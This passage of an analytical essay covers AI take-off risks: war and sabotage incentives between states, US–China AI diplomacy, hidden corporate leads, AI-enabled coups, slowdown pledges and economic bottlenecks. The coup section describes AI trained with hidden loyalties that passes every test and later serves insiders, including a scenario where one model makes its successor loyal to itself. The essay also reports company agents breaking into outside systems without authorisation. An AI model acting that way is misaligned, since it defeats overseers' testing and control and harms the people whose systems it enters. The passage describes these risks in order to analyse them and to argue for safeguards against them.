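| 1 year | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 4 weeks | 0.004 | 0.30 |

The two states can still reach a deal ten years before the take-off, but four weeks before it, even the most generous offer from the rising state is worth almost nothing to the declining one. A gift of land or money wouldn't help if the rising state could take it back later. Sharing the AI might help, because it would prevent the gap in power from opening.

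The declining state acts on what it believes, so the take-off doesn't have to be real. Suppose it expects to keep 0.5 if there is no take-off and to lose everything if there is one. An attack is worthwhile if:

chance of a take-off × chance that the attack stops it × 0.5 > cost of the attack

With a cost of 0.2 and an attack that is sure to work, the state should attack if it thinks a take-off is more than 40% likely, even though it would then fight a war over a take-off that might never have happened. If the attack has only a 50% chance of working, the threshold rises to 80%. If that chance is below 40%, the state should not attack even if it is certain a take-off is coming.

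If the declining state's nuclear arsenal would let it keep 0.35 after its rival's take-off, an attack could save it at most 0.15, which is less than the 0.2 it would lose by fighting, so it would do better to wait. Confidence in nuclear deterrence therefore makes war over AI less likely. Claims that superintelligence will soon make nuclear weapons useless could make war more likely, whether or not they are true.

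Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, likewise thinks that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for peace than AI's actual capabilities. But he doesn't assume that a state would attack just because it was behind. China might prefer to let American companies reach advanced AI first, then copy their work and use it more effectively. It would then want to spy on American laboratories, and attacking them would be counterproductive. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China does much the same when it steals OpenBrain's model.

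Two of the other contributors disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which states can't tell how advanced their rivals are, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the problem because it pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. In the example above, transparency helps if it shows that no take-off is near, but it gives the declining state even more reason to attack if it shows that the rival is four weeks away. Kreps's argument works for wars that start through misjudgement, but not for those that start because a state can't believe its rival's promises, since better information doesn't make those promises more believable.

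### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that this fear could be a source of stability. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. In their view, a state would sabotage a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating, if necessary, to bombing data centres. If every state expected this, none would make such a bid. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

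The proposal has an important advantage over a threat of war. Sabotage is much cheaper, so a rival is more likely to believe the threat. But the formula above shows a drawback:

| Type of attack | Cost | Chance of stopping the project | Attack if a take-off seems more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 0.2 | 100% | 40% |
| War | 0.2 | 50% | 80% |
| Sabotage | 0.05 | 100% | 10% |
| Sabotage | 0.05 | 50% | 20% |

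When sabotage is easy and effective, it is rational for states to attack rival AI projects on quite weak evidence. That might deter a reckless project, but it could also lead to constant attacks on ordinary ones.

A state can deter a take-off by threatening sabotage only if it can detect one coming. Satellites can photograph data centres, but a software intelligence explosion would take place on chips already installed, inside a company and out of public view. Spies could see more, and Situational Awareness describes security at American laboratories in 2024 as so poor that China could easily infiltrate them. It calls for the government to lock them down. Better security would protect the American lead but make it harder for China to check that no take-off was under way.

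**Red lines.** AI is automating research gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to act. A state that waited for complete automation might be too late, while one that acted at the first sign would have attacked by now. Mueller notes that a precise red line makes a threat more credible but lets a rival go right up to it safely. American and Russian leaders have also often failed to act when someone crossed a line they had drawn. Defenders of the proposal can answer that nuclear deterrence has survived much ambiguity, and that a state could start with minor sabotage as a warning. This is reasonable if progress takes years, but a fast take-off might be over before the warnings had any effect.

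An AI project is harder to stop if its computing is spread across many places. Mueller lists ways for a state to protect its AI industry, including hidden or reinforced sites and spare capacity in allied countries. He also notes that defence is difficult because the state has to protect chip factories, power supplies, software and staff, while an attacker can pick the weakest point.

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that research with a tenth of the computing power would still run at 40% of the usual speed. If so, destroying 90% of a leader's chips would stretch six months of work to 15. The delay would probably be longer in an automated laboratory, where the researchers are AIs that run on the same chips, but the leader could shorten it by buying or seizing replacements. A saboteur would have to keep attacking or use the extra months to catch up.

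The leader can threaten to retaliate if a rival attacks its AI, but it would gain little by damaging the rival's AI in return, since a state that is losing the race might happily accept losses on both sides. Mueller concludes that the leader would have to threaten something worse. Its nuclear and conventional forces may well deter a large missile attack on its data centres, but they are much less useful against subtle sabotage, especially if the leader can't prove who did it.

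The leader could also mistake an accident for an attack. Training runs fail for many ordinary reasons, and under this kind of deterrence every unexplained failure would look suspicious.

The threat still has some force despite these difficulties. Any government that feared a rival's take-off would consider sabotage even without the proposal, and a developer should expect that. But the threat is most useful against a large, slow and visible project, and weakest in the case that matters most here, where a company makes rapid progress in secret with chips it already has.

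### Agreements that a rival could check

Governments would have less need for sabotage if they could agree not to race, but Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He points out that when the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so a country that secretly built a few more would have gained very little. A country that cheated on an AI treaty would gain far more if a lead of a few months proved decisive.

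Aschenbrenner would prefer the United States and its allies to build up a lead of about two years. They could use some of that time for safety work, and once they were clearly going to win, they would offer to leave China alone and share the peaceful benefits if it accepted rules against the spread of dangerous AI. A longer lead would give the leader more time for safety research. But the offer faces the commitment problem, because China would have to trust a promise from a state that no longer had to keep it. The closer the United States came to winning, the less China could trust the promise, and the stronger China's reasons to attack first would become. Aschenbrenner recognises the danger of a first strike and expects the incentives for one to be "tremendous", at least initially.

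Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND and Perry World House collection, explain why AI is hard to inspect. A nuclear arsenal needs specialised facilities that inspectors can look for, but civilian and military AI often work in the same way, so inspectors would need to see a country's commercial and military secrets to tell what it was doing. They suggest that the leading states and companies form a kind of cartel, which would require military AI to have distinct hardware, digital watermarks or other features that set it apart from civilian AI. Companies might join to win government contracts or to keep access to valuable markets.

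This could help to control AI weapons, but it is less suited to a take-off, which would probably begin in a civilian company. An agreement to prevent a take-off would have to cover research inside laboratories. Brundage proposes common standards of safety and security, with independent audits to check compliance. States that met the standards could get early access to some of the benefits of AI, while those that didn't could face tariffs, financial sanctions or, in extreme cases, military threats. He thinks such threats would be less destabilising than a sudden pre-emptive strike because they would be based on standards everyone knew in advance. He also discusses ways to switch off AI hardware remotely, though these would need careful design to protect privacy and security.

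Even if inspections caught every violation, states would still have to decide how to respond. If cheating could produce a take-off within weeks, monthly inspections would be too slow. Rules that kept many chips from being used for AI research would give rivals more time, because a state that cheated would first have to move the chips back, and someone might notice.

States could also limit the weapons that would make a lead in AI decisive. Pimpale mentions caps on missile interceptors, satellite constellations and the computing power that states use for military research. Satellites and interceptors in orbit are much easier to count than improvements to an algorithm. If the caps protected a lagging state's ability to retaliate, it would have less to fear from its rival's take-off and so less reason to attack. Pimpale objects that a leader has no incentive to sign a treaty that benefits only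 the other side, but the leader would benefit too if the treaty made an attack on its own data centres less likely.

### The US–China dialogue

The two governments have so far agreed on something much more modest. On 25 September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. China's State Council confirmed it the next day as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are otherwise nearly identical. The two sides would discuss the risks and benefits of AI, hold their next exchange by November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

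On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

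An incident channel could help in a case like the break-in at Hugging Face. If an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese computers on their own initiative, China might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. The channel would be less useful if China feared that an American company was about to pull far ahead. The United States would have a reason to deny this whether or not it was true, and China would have no way to check.

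President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The Chinese account of the meeting also said there would be more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

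The most specific commitment came from Bessent the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says the two leaders agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. The agreement would be hard to verify, since an outsider can't easily tell whether a commander made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine.

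None of these commitments limits how fast either country develops AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese organisations had been able to rent in data centres abroad. China objected. Bessent said after the summit that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that the agreement on military decisions was unrelated to that competition. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

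## One company or one ruler pulling ahead

An AI lead too small to defeat a nuclear state could still upset the balance of power within the leading country. Several companies now have AI of similar quality, so none can do much with it that the others couldn't match. A take-off might end that parity, because a company can use its best model before anyone else does.

### A lead that outsiders can't see

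A company that uses a new model for its own research before selling it may be well on the way to the next model by the time its rivals can study this one. Outsiders may know very little about the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in April, Anthropic revealed what its unreleased model Claude Mythos could do. The model had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The public learned of this because Anthropic chose to announce it. Chan and colleagues point out that current reporting rules either cover AI research inside companies poorly or don't specify what companies must measure.

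The need for revenue limits how much AI a company can keep to itself, since chips are expensive and an unreleased model brings in no sales. But the chips that serve customers can also run automated researchers. As that research becomes more valuable, the company has more reason to move chips to it, so it might sell less of its best AI just as it was pulling ahead.

### How far behind the followers are

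Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, give a rough idea of how quickly a leader's advances spread. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its capabilities index, up from three months in Epoch AI's earlier estimate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives longer lags for two narrower skills:

| Comparison | Lag of open models |
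|---|---|
| Overall index, earlier estimate | 3 months (about 7 points) |
| Overall index, since January 2026 | 4 months (8 points) |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |

The four-month figure may understate how far the open models lag. At the recent trend of about 14 points a year, a gap of eight points is nearly seven months of progress.

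A lag in months is also a poor measure of how far a model trails the best one in capability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, an open model that scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June. It matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The leading company also changes. Anthropic had the best score on ARC-AGI-3 in March, and OpenAI had it in September. In November, Google claimed first place on an index of coding agents. If the lead keeps changing this often, luck may partly decide which company is ahead when progress starts to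 accelerate.

These lags might grow if AI progress accelerates, because followers learn a lot from what the leader releases. They can study a new product and train their own models on its answers (distillation). Both become impossible if the leader stops releasing its best models. The public figures also leave out the time a model spends in internal use. If a leader used a model privately for three months, an open model that matched it four months after release would be seven months behind. If progress were ten times faster, a seven-month lag would equal nearly six years of progress at today's pace.

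The changes of leader in 2026 are good evidence that no company has secured a lasting lead yet. They are weaker evidence about what would happen in a take-off, because companies were still selling their models at the time and AI had not clearly sped up progress.

### Taking power without accomplices

A company's lead would be most dangerous if someone could use it to take control of a government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take control of an established democracy.

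Nobody can seize a country alone. A ruler who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to carry out orders and technicians to keep things running, and any of them can refuse. In December 2024, the president of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, and the lawmakers who got inside voted within hours to end martial law.

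Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or informing on the others. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is about 0.6%. If AI can replace 95 of them, the chance that the remaining five all go along is about 77%. Chan and colleagues make the same point about the long run, when automating key functions of the state could reduce how much human support a ruler needs.

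Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways to get round this check. In the simplest, a head of state or a general replaces staff with AI that is openly loyal to them. This would do the most harm in the armed forces, where a commander with enough autonomous weapons would no longer need willing soldiers.

A company executive, or a few engineers with access to the training process, could also give an AI hidden loyalties by training it to behave normally in every test and serve them later. If the army then used it to run military robots, the robots could carry out a coup. A take-off makes this worse, because a model that does AI research could pass the loyalty on to its successors when few people still understand how those successors work. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 similarly designs Agent-5 to be loyal to Agent-4.

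Even if an AI system is not disloyal, the leaders of the project that built it, or officials who control the project, could gain power by keeping the system for themselves. If it were superhuman at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, they might use it to win elections, discredit opponents and gain key posts long before doing anything clearly illegal. That would make it hard to say when resistance was justified.

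**Safeguards.** Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to:

- write rules against helping with a coup into their models' instructions, with no exception for the company's own leaders;
- let independent experts search for hidden loyalties in the training data and code as well as in the model's behaviour;
- secure their systems against senior insiders;
- share their most capable AI with several independent groups.

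Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. They should also avoid merging AI development into one national project unless other dangers make it necessary. Chan and colleagues add that legislatures and courts could use AI to check the executive, and that citizens will need capable AI to detect and challenge abuses.

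The rule that AI must obey the law is hard to apply. South Korea's president claimed legal authority when he declared martial law in 2024, so a robot soldier that followed only lawful orders would have had to decide within minutes whether the decree was valid. A ruler who had already packed the courts could make almost any order lawful.

Sharing the best AI also carries risks, since every extra user is another possible source of theft or misuse. Giving access to courts, auditors and opposition parties seems wiser than publishing the model.

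### Force, rival institutions and the public

An AI company has no army, and even with a brilliant plan it would need armed force to hold a parliament building. Armed forces take years to replace people with robots, so a coup that relied on robots would probably have to wait until well after a take-off had begun. But persuasion and hacking don't require robots, and a small force can carry out a coup if the rest of the army stays in its barracks. Exclusive access to advanced AI could therefore become dangerous early, before the threat from loyal robot armies, which should come later and be easier to see.

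There is strong evidence that governments can still restrain the leading AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and restrict parts of it. But the same government powers would help a ruler who wants the AI for himself to get it.

The public can strike, protest and refuse to pay taxes. In South Korea, crowds gathered outside the parliament and helped obstruct the troops. Strikes would lose their force if machines could do the strikers' jobs, but that would require AI to take over much of the economy, not just AI research. During a short take-off, most electricity, food and transport would still depend on people.

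The plotters would also be taking a risk with their own AI, because they would have to give it great power while keeping out the people who might notice if it had aims of its own.

### Pledges to slow down

A slower race would give governments time to put such safeguards in place. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes its single request, that the United States support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, and it commits nobody to slow down. The signatories' reason,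 which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went a little further in September. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now he thought that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

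1. Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. The second faces legal obstacles because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support.

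OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed Amodei. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would limit misuse but widen the hidden lead. The two governments that mattered most were hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown and China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook".

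On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures do not address how fast a company develops AI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

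The companies have also stopped some work on their own. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, it said it would pause all other training and tool use by its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training exercises. Such pauses to fix problems can be costly, but the company decides when they end and has no obligations to its rivals.

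### Why a company might race anyway

Axios describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing even though all of them would be better off if they slowed down together. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 1, which they share if they finish level. If one races, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. If both race, the chance is 40%. On average, a company can expect:

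| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 0.5 | 0 |
| Company races | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0.3 each instead of the 0.5 they would get if both slowed down. Outside evaluators can't solve this alone, because a company would still gain by racing even if they proved that its rival had slowed down. The company would also need to face a penalty for racing.

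Now suppose a single company's racing carries a 60% chance of disaster. Racing against a cautious rival is then worth only 0.4, so each company would prefer to slow down if it could be sure the other would too. In this case, evaluators might be enough. How much they help therefore depends partly on how dangerous the companies believe the race is.

A voluntary delay also sacrifices more progress as development speeds up. A company that is three months ahead loses half its lead if it delays for six weeks. At ten times today's pace, those six weeks would hold up more than a year's worth of today's progress, so the temptation to break a promise to delay would be greatest during a take-off.

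### Anthropic's speed limit

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its security and alignment work hadn't progressed enough. Freedom Bunker reports that the company has also paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. A six-week delay is a real sacrifice in a close race, but it would take almost nine of them to gain one of the extra years Amodei wanted.

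Anthropic has also begun to limit the feedback loop directly. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, nobody at the company may use that model to improve future ones, except for safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law requiring every frontier company to observe a similar wait, initially 60 to 90 days.

Such a wait would set a minimum generation time, which rules out infinite growth under Ord's theorem. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year and a 60-day wait about six. If each generation doubled capability, it would still grow 16-fold or 64-fold in a year. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year, so for now the rule does little more than give people time to examine each model.

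Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that the legal wait would apply to models that are much more capable than earlier ones, so a company might try to avoid it by advancing in many small steps. The law would also let regulators block training or internal use of a model whose safeguards hadn't kept up with its abilities, but Amodei doesn't propose specific thresholds. Risk assessments would be due when a company starts to train a model or use it internally, not only when it releases one. This would help with leads that outsiders can't see.

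Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six researchers from the evaluator METR have had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees since mid-October. But Diario TI reports that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Other companies have kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker counts four frontier models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, though a single morning's price is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

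Some critics object to who would control the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is right about the dangers of a commercial race but doubts that the company winning it should have so much say. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI start-up, complains that Amodei has no plan to keep the officials who control the off switch honest. This is a serious objection for anyone worried about coups. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law could let a government slow every company except its favourite.

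Other critics think the plan is too weak. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that Anthropic's effort to stay ahead encourages its rivals to race too. Amodei admits being ahead speeds up the field, but he believes a leader can do more to raise its rivals' standards. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further, with a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Punto Informatico thinks an AI law may have a better chance in the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, but Trump could veto it.

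## Slower change through the economy and society

Laws like the one Amodei proposes would slow AI down inside the companies that build it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think a stronger brake already exists outside those companies, where people have to work out what to do with AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) classes AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so. They don't expect the models to stop improving, so if they are right, AI could advance quickly in the laboratory while most of the economy changed little for years.

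### From the laboratory to the factory floor

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at an AI conference in Seoul, illustrates the argument with software engineering:

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Capability | Models get better at writing code |
| Products | Companies build coding agents around the models |
| Early adoption | Engineers learn how to supervise the agents |
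| Adaptation | Firms reorganise, perhaps by writing all their own software |

Narayanan expects adaptation to take decades, as it did with electricity. Early factories had one steam engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, when firms had rearranged their factories around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers. The electricity companies couldn't make these changes for the factories, and Narayanan thinks AI companies can't reorganize their customers' work for them either.

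Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have no better brains than people in the ancient world, but they can do far more because they have more knowledge and better tools. AI is another such tool, so its power depends largely on what people let it do. A cure for cancer designed by an AI would still have to go through clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years. Some tasks, such as forecasting the weather precisely a year ahead, may be impossible at any level of intelligence.

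The comparison with electricity is less convincing for new firms. Factory owners were slow to switch partly because they had built their plants around steam, whereas a firm that starts with AI has nothing to rearrange. AI might also do some of the planning and retraining that took people a long time. But Narayanan says adaptation has hardly begun even in software, so nobody has yet seen AI speed it up.

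### How Narayanan and Kapoor have answered 2026

The rapid spread of coding agents seemed to challenge the slow view. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, reply that writing code was never the bottleneck. Engineers also have to decide what to build, then test it, maintain it and take responsibility when it fails. AI speeds up writing code much more than it speeds up these other tasks.

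They also doubt most reports of mass lay-offs caused by AI. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies to state on their lay-off notices whether AI was a reason. By late May 2026, only one company had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. In a survey they cite, 59% of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when explaining cuts because it sounded better than a shortage of money.

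AI has had some effect on jobs, however. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Federal Reserve economists who found that the number of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If that gap lasted five years, there would be about 14% fewer engineers than otherwise.

Hacking posed a harder problem for this view. The journalist Derek Thompson praised the original essay's account of the economy but asked what would follow if it were wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company first. Their argument about hacking depends on helping defenders keep up. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict which models companies can release, partly because rivals can match a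 leading model within months.

The claim that capability isn't power has an important limit, because nothing delays a cyberattack the way clinical trials delay a new drug. If developers behind the leader caught up within months, defenders would need to prepare in that time, and a fast take-off would leave them less time.

Narayanan discussed recursive self-improvement in July. He thinks it could happen in the lab without putting people out of work, but he accepts that a "discontinuity" of this kind could eventually make his framework obsolete. He also points out that an AI that "built its successor" might only have tried many small changes and kept the ones that worked. Replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of AI researchers worldwide would be a much greater achievement.

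*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both of the agents' results. Narayanan and Kapoor titled their August essay "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". The "yet" is sensible because the evidence comes from two case studies.

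Some newer evidence supports the other side. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes a METR report on Anthropic, whose researchers guess that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the company's current acceleration. Their guess is based on Anthropic's internal measure of capability and on data that outsiders can't check. Even if it is right, it concerns progress inside an AI company, which Narayanan expects to run well ahead of the economy.

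### Bottlenecks and the tenfold bound

Economists have a second explanation for slow change, which applies even if every firm adopts AI at once. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model production as a set of tasks, some of which machines can do. Machine work becomes cheap and plentiful, but a firm can't use it to replace every other task, so growth depends on the essential tasks that are still hard to improve. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares these tasks to the weak links in a chain.

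The tenfold limit on partly automated research applies to other work too. If a product takes ten hours of work and AI does nine of them instantly, output per hour rises tenfold, then stops until something speeds up the last hour. In general, if a share s of the work becomes instantaneous, the limit is 1/(1−s):

| Share of work that becomes instantaneous | Greatest gain with fixed proportions | Greatest gain with some switching |
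|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.5-fold | 2.25-fold |
| Half | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |

The middle column assumes that every product needs the same mix of tasks as before. The last column assumes that firms and customers can replace some expensive work with cheap work, with an elasticity of substitution of ½. For example, a hospital might replace some nurse visits with constant AI monitoring. The tenfold bound is therefore exact only if no such substitution is possible.

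People may also have to change jobs before total output can rise. Suppose AI takes over the work of 90 of a firm's 100 staff. If those 90 can learn the remaining work, the firm can produce ten times as much. If they can't, it produces the same amount with ten staff. Output per hour rises tenfold in both cases, but in the second, the whole gain comes from cutting jobs.

The tenfold bound limits how far output can rise before machines learn the remaining tasks, but not how fast. At 2% a year, output per hour takes about 116 years to rise tenfold. If AI achieved this in 20 years, growth would average about 12% a year.

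The model can also explain why two centuries of automation haven't caused runaway growth. When tasks are needed in fixed proportions and machines take over 2% of the remaining work each year, output per hour rises by about 2% a year, whether machines started with a tenth of all work or nine-tenths. Growth accelerates only if machines take over a larger fraction of the remaining work each year. If machines eventually do all the work, this limit on growth disappears.

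### Narrow and broad capability

AI research could accelerate even if bottlenecks still held back the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve AI software, from broad capability, which helps produce goods and services. The feedback loop in which AI improves its own software requires only narrow capability.

AI could improve unevenly because it learns more easily from work it can check quickly, such as making a program run faster, than from work such as running a school. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capability. AI might then solve old problems in mathematics and find new materials while making slow progress at messier work.

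Even if software progress accelerates, broad capability would accelerate only if better software kept improving it. For example, software progress accelerates if a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 1.2%. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, broad capability then also accelerates if the same 1% improvement weakens software's effect on broad capability by less than 0.2%. If the effect fades faster than that, AI keeps getting better at improving software, but the gains elsewhere shrink.

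But the separation might not last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system optimizing for higher benchmark scores could discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while in use. Either discovery could quickly make AI better at the messier work.

Even without such a discovery, narrow capability can be dangerous. An AI can easily check whether an attack on a computer has worked, so hacking could improve along with AI research.

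### Loops through the whole economy

Economic growth could also help AI to overcome its bottlenecks. Better AI raises output, which pays for more chips and data, and these make AI better still. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, developed a general theory of such linked loops. Growth accelerates if a 1% increase in everything that accumulates, such as software, chips and data, makes it all accumulate more than 1% faster. (Strictly, the increases have to be in the right proportions.)

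Here is an example with just software and chips:

| | Effect on the pace of software progress | Effect on the pace of chip production |
|---|---|---|
| 1% better software | 0.6% faster | 0.5% faster |
| 1% more chips | 0.5% faster | 0.6% faster |
| Both | 1.1% faster | 1.1% faster |

The software loop would fade by itself because 0.6 is less than 1, and so would the chip loop, but together they pass the threshold. If software's effect on chips and chips' effect on software were each 0.3 instead of 0.5, the total would be 0.9 and growth would not accelerate.

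Cunningham and colleagues apply this theory to AI. In their version, the strengths of the software loop and the loops through the economy must add up to more than 1. Their estimate and Naam's, both discussed earlier, put the software loop between 0.1 and 0.6. The loops through the economy would then have to supply the remaining 0.4 to 0.9.

Better AI can speed up further AI progress through the economy only if automation spreads and raises output. Otherwise, any acceleration has to come from AI improving its own software. The loops through the economy are also slower than this software loop, because people have to build factories and power stations. An acceleration that relied on them might transform the economy within a decade or two without being a fast take-off.

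An AI company can start a smaller version of the loop by spending its revenue on chips, even if the wider economy hardly changes. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies' revenue has about tripled each year, though investors still provide most of the money the companies spend. Growth this fast can't continue for long unless the wider economy grows too. If AI spending started at 1% of the economy and tripled every year while the economy stayed the same size, it would reach 81% after four years.

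Local opposition could slow the expansion sooner. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Even small delays in selling new models would leave less revenue for the next round of chips.

### What firms have gained so far

The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same question in a US Census survey. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, the share would take almost five years to reach 50%. Adoption often speeds up before it levels off, so this could happen sooner. But a firm counts as a user well before it has reorganised its work around AI.

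Many people who use AI at work use it for only a small part of the day. Older figures in Narayanan's slides, which share the title of the 2025 essay, show that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The effect on productivity has been smaller still. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine-tenths of whom said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. These forecasts imply slightly fewer jobs and growth that is far from explosive. Executives may be poor at forecasting a technology that changes this fast, but they should have a fair idea of how it has affected their firms so far.

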